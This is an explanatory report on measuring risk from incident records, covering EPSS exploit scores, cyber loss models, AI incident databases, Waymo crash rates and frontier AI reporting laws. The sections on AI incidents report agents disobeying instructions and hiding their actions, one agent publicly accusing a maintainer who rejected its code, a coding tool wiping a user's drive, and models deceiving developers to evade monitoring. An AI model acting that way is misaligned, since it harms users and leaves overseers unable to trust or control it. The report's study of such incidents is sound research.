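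The president cannot abolish the Chemical Safety Board alone because the Clean Air Act established it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025). Congress, however, could stop funding the board without changing the law. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration requested $0 and expected the board to begin closing before the year started. Congress instead approved $14 million in January 2026, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

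The administration tried again in April to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), and a House subcommittee approved $8.2 million for 2027, a cut of more than 41 percent. On 26 May, a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, as Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports. The full House committee then restored the $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The disaster may have influenced the vote, but Congress had rejected every earlier attempt to close the board without a disaster to prompt it. A stopgap law signed on 2 September funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026, or until Congress passes full-year budgets.

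The CSB has therefore been harder to abolish than its size would suggest, but it can lose capacity without a vote to close it. Its budget has been flat since 2023 while inflation has raised its costs. In May 2026, three of the five board seats were vacant, according to the member of Congress who represents Longview.

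## Which cyber risks can be estimated from incident data, and which cannot?

Of all these fields, cybersecurity is the most like frontier AI. Its systems are software that changes with every update, attackers adapt to defenses, and victims often don't disclose their losses. Even so, the field has produced one public risk estimate, the probability that attackers will try to exploit a particular software flaw in the next 30 days. It offers much less help to companies that want to know how likely they are to suffer a breach, or what a breach would cost.

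### Giving every flaw a number

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets one identifier. The Log4Shell flaw, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Without shared identifiers, two security companies might use different names for the same flaw, and nobody could reliably combine their records.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each CVE into its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts have traditionally given each entry a list of affected products and a severity score from 0 to 10. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. At the end of 2022 that list had 866 entries, while the CVE list had 192,035 (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*).

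Severity scores indicate how much harm a flaw could do, but not how likely anyone is to use it. A company that fixes every flaw scoring 7 or above may have to fix more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security (2026), which develops the 30-day estimates. Few companies could keep up. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed 15.5 percent of its open flaws in a month.

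### How EPSS produces a probability

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates every day the probability that each published CVE will be exploited. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores for free. The first version used 16 facts about each flaw and could run in a spreadsheet, while the third, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477.

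| Input to version 3 | Variables | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the affected software | 1,096 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Type of weakness | 188 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Terms in the description | 147 | CVE list |
| Number and kind of references | 17 | CVE list and National Vulnerability Database |
| Components of the severity score | 15 | National Vulnerability Database |
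| Published attack code and hacking tools | 7 | GitHub, Exploit-DB, Metasploit and four scanning tools |
| Mentions on watch lists and Twitter | 6 | CISA, Google, Trend Micro and Twitter |
| Age of the flaw | 1 | CVE list |

The model learns which of these facts matter from a record of what attackers did. Four organisations supplied this record from sensors around the world. Some sensors protect real networks, and others are honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Most sensors recognise an attack by matching it against known patterns. Counting each flaw once for every day on which someone tried to exploit it, they recorded 6.4 million cases between July 2016 and December 2022. These cases involved 12,243 flaws, or 6.4 percent of all those published.

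The developers used the CVE identifier to match each attack to the facts about the flaw it exploited. They trained the model on past dates, for which they already knew what had happened next. The model consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and every new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. If someone publishes working attack code for a flaw, the flaw's score can rise the next day.

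*Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026), a security blog post, lists the EPSS scores of seven flaws, looked up in September 2026. Four of them, including Log4Shell, scored above 99 percent. A flaw in Juniper network equipment scored only 1.7 percent, although CISA had confirmed that attackers had used it. The score can be low despite confirmed attacks because the attack requires access to the device itself and has appeared in only a few targeted operations, which the sensors are unlikely to pick up. A low score therefore means that widespread attacks are unlikely, but a company that expects skilled attackers to single it out should not treat the flaw as safe.

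EPSS also reports a percentile, which is easy to mistake for the probability. Most flaws score close to zero, so a flaw in Rockwell industrial equipment with a probability of 9.5 percent ranked higher than 95 percent of all CVEs.

### How good the predictions are

Watching one flaw for a month can't show whether its EPSS score of 1.7 percent was right. But if 1,000 flaws each have that score and the scores are accurate, attackers should target about 17 of them that month. EPSS covers more than 318,000 flaws, so its developers can test its accuracy on a large sample every month, while reactor analysts would have to wait centuries for a comparable test.

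*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the first version of the model, evaluates it by efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to target, and coverage is the share of targeted flaws that the model flagged. With a cutoff of 36 percent, version 3 had an efficiency of 78.5 percent and a coverage of 67.8 percent, according to Jacobs and colleagues. If attackers were going to target 1,000 flaws, a company using that cutoff would fix 678 of them in time and miss 322. It would also fix 186 flaws that attackers were not going to target. A lower cutoff would catch more of the 322 but lead to more unnecessary fixes.

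The area under a curve of efficiency against coverage summarises this trade-off across all cutoffs, and a perfect model scores 1. Version 5 was released on 15 June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. It scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Version 3 scored 0.779, but on different data, so its higher score doesn't show that the model has become worse.

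The figure measures only how well the model ranks flaws. If the developers halved every score, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong. Testing the probabilities requires a separate check that attackers target about 10 percent of the flaws that score 10 percent. Empirical Security says version 5 does better on this too, but its announcement gives no figures. The firm also sells services based on EPSS, so an independent test would be more convincing. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the code. Outsiders can download the scores for any past day and compare them with public records of attacks, but they can't repeat the developers' test.

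Estimates of the base rate, the share of published flaws that attackers ever exploit, differ. Empirical Security puts it at about 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, well below the 6.4 percent in the earlier paper. But its figure may cover only the period of its test, not the whole life of a flaw. Empirical Security also says that random guessing would score about 0.025 on that test, and such a score roughly equals the share of flaws that attackers target during the test.

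EPSS was possible because software flaws have properties that most cyber risks lack. The CVE list gives each known flaw a shared identifier and shows how many there are, so the developers can count the flaws that nobody attacked. Sensors record attempted attacks even if no one admits to a breach, much as flight recorders capture an unstable approach whether or not the pilot reports it. EPSS forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days, which is short enough for the developers to find and correct their mistakes.

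### From an attempted attack to a breach

A company needs two more probabilities to turn an EPSS score into its own risk from a flaw:

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{attacks somewhere}) \times P(\text{attack on us} \mid \text{attacks somewhere}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack on us})$$

Suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 50 percent, the company has a 2 percent chance of being among the targets, and an attack on it would succeed 10 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 percent over the month. EPSS supplies only the first number. If the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent, the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, even if the EPSS score is accurate. The company would also have to add the risk from stolen passwords, dishonest staff and flaws that have no CVE number.

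Many victims never discover a breach and others don't disclose it, so counting breaches directly is not a reliable way to avoid this calculation. The best-known public collection is Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines cases from Verizon's investigators and many partner organisations. It is useful for learning how attackers get in, but it can't show how likely a company is to suffer a breach, because the cases are not a random sample and nobody knows how many organisations could have appeared in it.

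Changes in who contributes data can also distort trends. Suppose 250 of 1,000 cases one year involve ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The next year, a firm that specialises in ransomware cases starts contributing and adds 200 of them. Ransomware's share rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, even if attackers have done nothing differently.

Insurers can calculate a rate of claims because they know how many policies they have sold. But most of this data is private, and insured companies are not typical because insurers often require certain security measures before offering cover. Claims data also leaves out losses below the deductible and the part of any loss above the policy limit.

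The cost of breaches is harder to estimate than their frequency because a few disasters can account for most of the total. If 99 breaches cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million. An analyst whose sample misses the disaster would estimate $100,000. Losses are also correlated, because one flaw in popular software can hit thousands of policyholders in the same week. Common-cause failures in reactors pose the same difficulty, and several years without such an event do little to rule one out.

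### Estimating losses with FAIR

Companies that lack such data often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature attempt to bring an insurer's style of calculation to cyber risk. In its simplest form,

$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{cost per success}$$

If there are ten serious attempts a year, each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. FAIR users normally give each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution of losses, from which a manager can read, for example, the chance of losing more than $1 million.

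This makes the assumptions explicit, so colleagues can argue about each separately. But the simulation doesn't improve the ranges, which are only as good as the evidence behind them. If the chance of success could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the expected loss could be anywhere from $20,000 to $400,000.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent. Suppose that for half the year a company has an old server online that attracts more attackers and is easier to break into. While the server is online, the company faces attempts at a rate of 15 a year, each with an 8 percent chance of success. Otherwise, the rate is 5 a year and the chance is 2 percent. The averages are still ten attempts and 5 percent, and multiplying them gives 0.5 successful attacks a year. The correct figure is 0.65, because most attempts come when the company is most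 vulnerable.

A company would need a long time to discover such an error from its own experience. At 0.65 successful attacks a year, it still has a 27 percent chance of going two years without one. Companies could learn faster by pooling their results, if they defined an attack and its cost the same way. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to review cyber policy, proposed a federal Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect such data.

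### A reporting law that has yet to take effect

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could supply some of the missing data. Congress passed it in 2022, a year after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline. It will require organisations in 16 sectors, from hospitals to chemical plants, to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed deadlines or targets for finishing the rule in October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

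CISA estimated that its 2024 draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). That would give analysts a rough denominator, though they would need to allow for under-reporting. CISA could subpoena victims that did not report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), but only if it already suspected an incident. Counting organisations also has the same weakness as counting chemical sites, because a small clinic and a national telephone company would each count as one.

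Critics say the draft rule covers too many organisations, defines incidents vaguely and duplicates dozens of existing rules. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called it "not good", according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). A narrower rule would be cheaper to follow and might get better compliance. For estimating incident rates, the definition matters more than the number of organisations covered, because reports from 50,000 organisations that agree on what a substantial incident is would produce a more reliable rate than reports from 316,000 organisations that use different definitions.

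Most reporting is currently voluntary. In November CISA introduced a more detailed form that uses standard terms for attackers' methods, which should make it easier to recognise when two reports describe the same campaign. Individual investigations can add detail about causes. Between 2022 and 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel often compared to the NTSB, published reviews of a few major cases, including Log4Shell. Like the chemical board's investigations, these reviews covered too few cases to estimate rates.

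### More flaws than analysts can process

Funding for the CVE programme, on which EPSS depends, has also been insecure. In April 2025 the federal contract that pays for the programme came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it by 11 months, as Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported. CISA has since promised to keep paying, but the programme's board has not seen the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. A proposal in Congress would write CISA's role into law, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials want to avoid rules that would make the programme harder to adapt.

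The number of new CVEs is growing faster than forecasters expected. There were 48,171 in 2025. In February 2026 FIRST forecast about 50,000 for the year (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and by June it had raised its forecast to about 66,000. The count passed 67,000 in mid-September (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026). In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, about twice the 2025 total.

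AI tools now find flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the rise in recorded flaws does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. Mozilla used these tools to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox, which probably made the browser safer. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that some organisations have also been adding old flaws to the CVE list. It also reports that the burden of urgent patching has stayed flat and that the urgent share of CVEs has held steady, but both can't remain true while the total grows. If 5 percent of flaws are urgent, doubling the total from 48,000 to 96,000 doubles the urgent ones from 2,400 to 4,800.

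NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, they have given priority to flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. NIST still lists the rest but does not plan to enrich them immediately (NIST, 2026).

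That could affect EPSS, since 1,299 of the 1,477 inputs to version 3 came from NIST's database. This count doesn't show how much each input matters, though, and the developers have since added other sources. Details are most likely to be missing for flaws in less prominent software that have not yet been exploited, and predictions would be especially useful for these. Tom Alrich, who works on standards for naming software, told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected product. A company can't automatically match such a record to the software it runs, even if the EPSS score is accurate.

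Some of the new records are also false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fakes had still reached the national database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, so many fake records would lower the apparent rate of exploitation even if real attacks continued as before.

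Nobody can use these records to measure how much of the growth in flaws or attacks is due to AI. People who file a CVE seldom note whether AI found the flaw or wrote the faulty code, and none of the inputs to EPSS version 3 concerns AI. A honeypot may record the same malicious request whether a person or an AI agent sent it. Help Net Security points out that flaws in the short-lived applications that AI assistants produce for individual users often never reach a CVE registry.

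## What incident records exist for AI, and do any of them yield rates?

Cybersecurity records seldom show whether AI played a part in an attack. Several public collections cover AI incidents, and the largest has about 18,000 entries. None of them can yield a rate, because they don't measure how much people use the systems involved. Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies record both crashes and miles driven.

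### Collections built from the news

Sean McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, with aviation and nuclear power as his models. Anyone can submit a report, and most submissions are news stories. Editors review them, give each new event an ID number, and file further stories about the same event under that number. They do not investigate the events, and the database's definition of an incident covers "alleged" harm.

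The database's ID numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. It added 101 entries between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 and 109 in the periods covered by Atherton's next two roundups, and 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The last increase is 36 percent, but Atherton warns that the entries do not all describe events from the months in which editors added them, so the increase could come from editors clearing a backlog rather than from more incidents.

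The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which instead searches the news automatically, groups articles about the same event and uses AI to write the summaries and labels. On 1 October 2026 it contained about 18,000 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

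Much of the difference arises because the monitor counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. Nine of the first 16 entries it listed for 29 September 2026 were hazards. One was a McKinsey forecast that 11 million American workers would have to change occupation by 2035, and another was a bank's warning that a shopping agent from Meta could take revenue from Apple. A total that combines such warnings with frauds and wrongful account deletions is hard to interpret.

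The monitor can also record many events as one entry. A think tank's study of nearly 700 cases of AI systems misbehaving became OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). In August, a news story about more than 300 incidents in one month became OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). These two entries represent about 1,000 events, but each counts the same as an entry for a single lawsuit or a single fake photograph of a crocodile.

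The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. Adding the two totals would count nearly every incident twice.

### Near misses, causes and harms

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions behind these collections. The AI Incident Database includes near misses. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so its monitor needs a second category for hazards. AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm, but an incident must be sudden and have become public. A lending model that wrongly turns down applicants for years might therefore not qualify, and neither would a serious failure that a company kept secret. The laws that require developers to report incidents use even narrower definitions.

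Once an event is in a database, editors can classify it by its cause or by the harm it did. In one case from early 2026 or shortly before, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it wiped a drive containing years of photographs and client work. Under the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, which the AI Incident Database hosts, editors would record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each answer as known or possible. Under a harm scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they would record a loss of property. MIT's tracker has both kinds of scheme. Its causal scheme classifies events by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional and when they arose, and its other scheme sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

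An engineer looking for a fault to fix needs incidents classified by cause, while an insurer needs them classified by harm. A database can do both, so choosing between schemes is less of a problem than applying them consistently. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the AI Incident Database's schemes had been applied to every entry. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used its language model to classify every entry, but the accuracy of those labels depends on the model.

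In a pilot check for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the models but not about the ratings, because a trend in severe incidents depends on people agreeing about which incidents are severe. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on a different task, placing incidents in the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. Rewritten instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

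### Why more entries need not mean more danger

As with hospital reports, an AI incident database can grow because people use AI more or report more of its failures, even if each use is as safe as before. These databases don't measure how much people use AI or what share of its failures they report, and both have probably grown since 2022.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, based on the AI Incident Database. That increase alone doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous to use. If use doubled each year and the database's coverage stayed the same, the number of incidents per use fell by a quarter each year.

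The OECD uses all AI news as its denominator and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of it. But this share only describes the makeup of news coverage. If AI news doubles while reported incidents rise by half, the share falls by 25 percent, and a week full of product launches would lower it further.

Shares within a database can mislead in the same way. In MIT's tracker, the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and manipulation rose. If capability and robustness failures accounted for 40 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 200 the next, their share would fall from 40 to 30 percent even though their number rose by half. The tracker's developers describe its trends as only indicative.

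The databases are much better at showing that something happens than at showing how often it happens. One well-documented case of scammers using a cloned voice is enough to warn a bank, just as one report of a misprinted chart was enough to warn air traffic controllers.

### Counting agents that disobey

News reports tend to miss technical failures that hurt nobody, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for them on social media. For its study of nearly 700 cases, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), it searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems acting against their instructions or hiding what they had done. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work.

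| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The highest score, 8, went to an agent that had submitted a change to a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Most cases were much smaller, and 516 of the 698 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 cases.

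To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the chosen model agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. However, the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, while in the full set only about 1 post in 200 passed. If the model wrongly passed just 0.1 percent of the posts that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 cases, or a fifth, would be false. The test was too small to detect an error rate that low.

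Merging posts also makes the total uncertain. The software could combine posts that named the same product and the same kind of action, came within 60 days of each other and used similar enough words. Two people who each lost files to the same coding agent in the same month might therefore be counted as one incident. The researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand and acknowledge that the total could be slightly too high or too low.

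Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about the subject therefore does not fully explain the increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and if people ran agents about five times as often, the rate per run would have stayed about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that to calculate a rate, they would need to know how many times a model could have misbehaved and didn't.

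The think tank has since turned the project into a standing Loss of Control Observatory. It counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. That is close to the figure for the month to 12 March, so if the method is unchanged, the steep growth of the winter did not continue. The observatory's total for 2026 has passed 1,600, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. The AI Incident Database has accumulated about that many since it began. Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, who are more likely than hospitals or banks to post their failures on X.

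Companies that run AI systems could estimate incident rates better, because their servers log every request and the number of requests would supply the missing denominator. They would still need people to report incidents, as people did for 38.3 percent of incidents in the study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

### Self-driving cars and their miles

In June 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving driverless systems, such as Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so companies must still report a crash if the software handed back control just before the impact.

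Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of driverless cars. The changes reduced paperwork, but counts from before and after them are comparable only if the older crashes are reclassified under the new rules.

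NHTSA can fine companies that file incomplete reports under the order, a power that no public AI incident database has. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The federal order does not require companies to report how many miles each system has driven, so its data alone yield crash counts but not rates. The counts are especially hard to compare for driver-assistance systems, because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of and report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

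Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive, so crash rates can be calculated. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in four American cities, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes per mile involving a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 96 percent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Waymo has since published updates covering more than twice as many miles, with broadly similar results.

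The intervals matter most for the most serious crashes because there are so few. If driverless cars had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the reduction would be 85 percent. But with the Jeffreys prior, the 95 percent interval would run from about 51 to 97 percent, even if the human figure were exactly right.

Most objections to Waymo's comparison concern the human crash rate, which may not be exactly right. NHTSA has estimated that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers scale up the human rate to allow for them. If that correction were entirely unjustified, an apparent 80 percent reduction in injury crashes would really be 71 percent. Dense city streets also have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so the researchers reweighted the human data to match where Waymo's cars drove. They left out freeways,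 so the result doesn't cover freeway driving.

Other critics argue that the human average is too easy to beat, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced typical traffic, but a tougher one is more relevant to a sober driver with a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a tougher comparison using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Using claims avoids the problem of crashes that are not reported to police, but Waymo was again involved in the study, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

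None of this shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated for RAND, an American research organisation, how far the cars would have to drive to show that. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

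Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, and the equivalent test for injuries needed only 3.9 million miles. Waymo therefore has a good deal of evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. At the current national average, we would expect only about two deaths in even 200 million miles of driving. New software can also change how the cars behave before they have driven enough miles for the test.

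### Who does which of the six tasks

| Record | Detect and report | Verify and classify | Measure exposure | Analyse | Publish | Revise estimates and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news | Editors, several schemes | No | Roundups and research | Yes | No formal role |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Own definitions and categories | No | Little | Yes | No formal role |
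| OECD monitor | Automated news search | AI labels | No | Trend charts | Yes | No formal role |
| MIT tracker | None of its own | Language model, spot checks | No | By cause and harm | Yes | Improves its own labels |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | Language model, some manual review | No | Trends and cases | Yes | Advises governments |
| NHTSA's crash order | Companies, by law | NHTSA can question and fine | No | Defect investigations | Yes | Can lead to recalls |
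| Waymo's comparison | Company logs and crash reports | Company researchers | Yes | Rates with intervals | Yes | Updates as miles accumulate |

Even for self-driving cars, the company whose safety is in question produces the crash rate, while the regulator has the power to demand changes. Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that its cameras had recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. None of these cases involved a collision. Waymo recalled its software that December to correct the problem.

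## What must frontier AI developers report, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Frontier AI developers must now report some incidents by law, but these requirements are much narrower than the federal order that makes Waymo and Tesla report crashes. American state laws require reports mainly when a model has already caused deaths, injuries or enormous losses. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly strayed outside their tests and reached real companies and government websites, and most of these events appear to have fallen below the states' reporting thresholds. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of them only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators.

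### What counts as a reportable incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are in effect the model itself), alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
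2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
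4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth form covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. The first form requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. On a plain reading, the second form would not cover a cyberattack by an AI agent that cost its victims $900 million. A fall in the victims' share prices would not count toward the damage threshold, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

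Illinois copied this definition into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York adopted it in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had used thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", for an incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no threshold for the number of victims or the cost of the damage, so a cyberattack that did a few million euros' worth of damage might qualify. Near misses do not qualify, because the definition requires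 actual harm.

The Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed its requirements for these systems, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and already applies. It requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets more specific deadlines for companies that have signed it.

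| Rule | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal testing | Exposure data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules: December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident | 2 days (infrastructure), 10 (death) or 15 (other harm) | National authorities | No | Only tests in real-world conditions | No | None required |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No | Uncertain for unreleased models | No | None required |
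| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only certain deception | Yes, with an exception for some deception tests | No | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only certain deception | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yearly report on AI safety |
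| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Only certain deception | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2029 |
| US agencies' practices | October 2026, voluntary | Control incident | None for voluntary reports | NIST and the National Security Agency | Yes | Yes, the main subject | No | Encouraged where appropriate |

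California and Illinois also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours, but the deadlines can be even further apart because the two periods can start at different times. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The Illinois period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on 5 March but don't confirm it until 26 March, the Illinois report is due on 8 March. In California, a company that counts confirmation as discovery could wait until 10 April, 33 days later.

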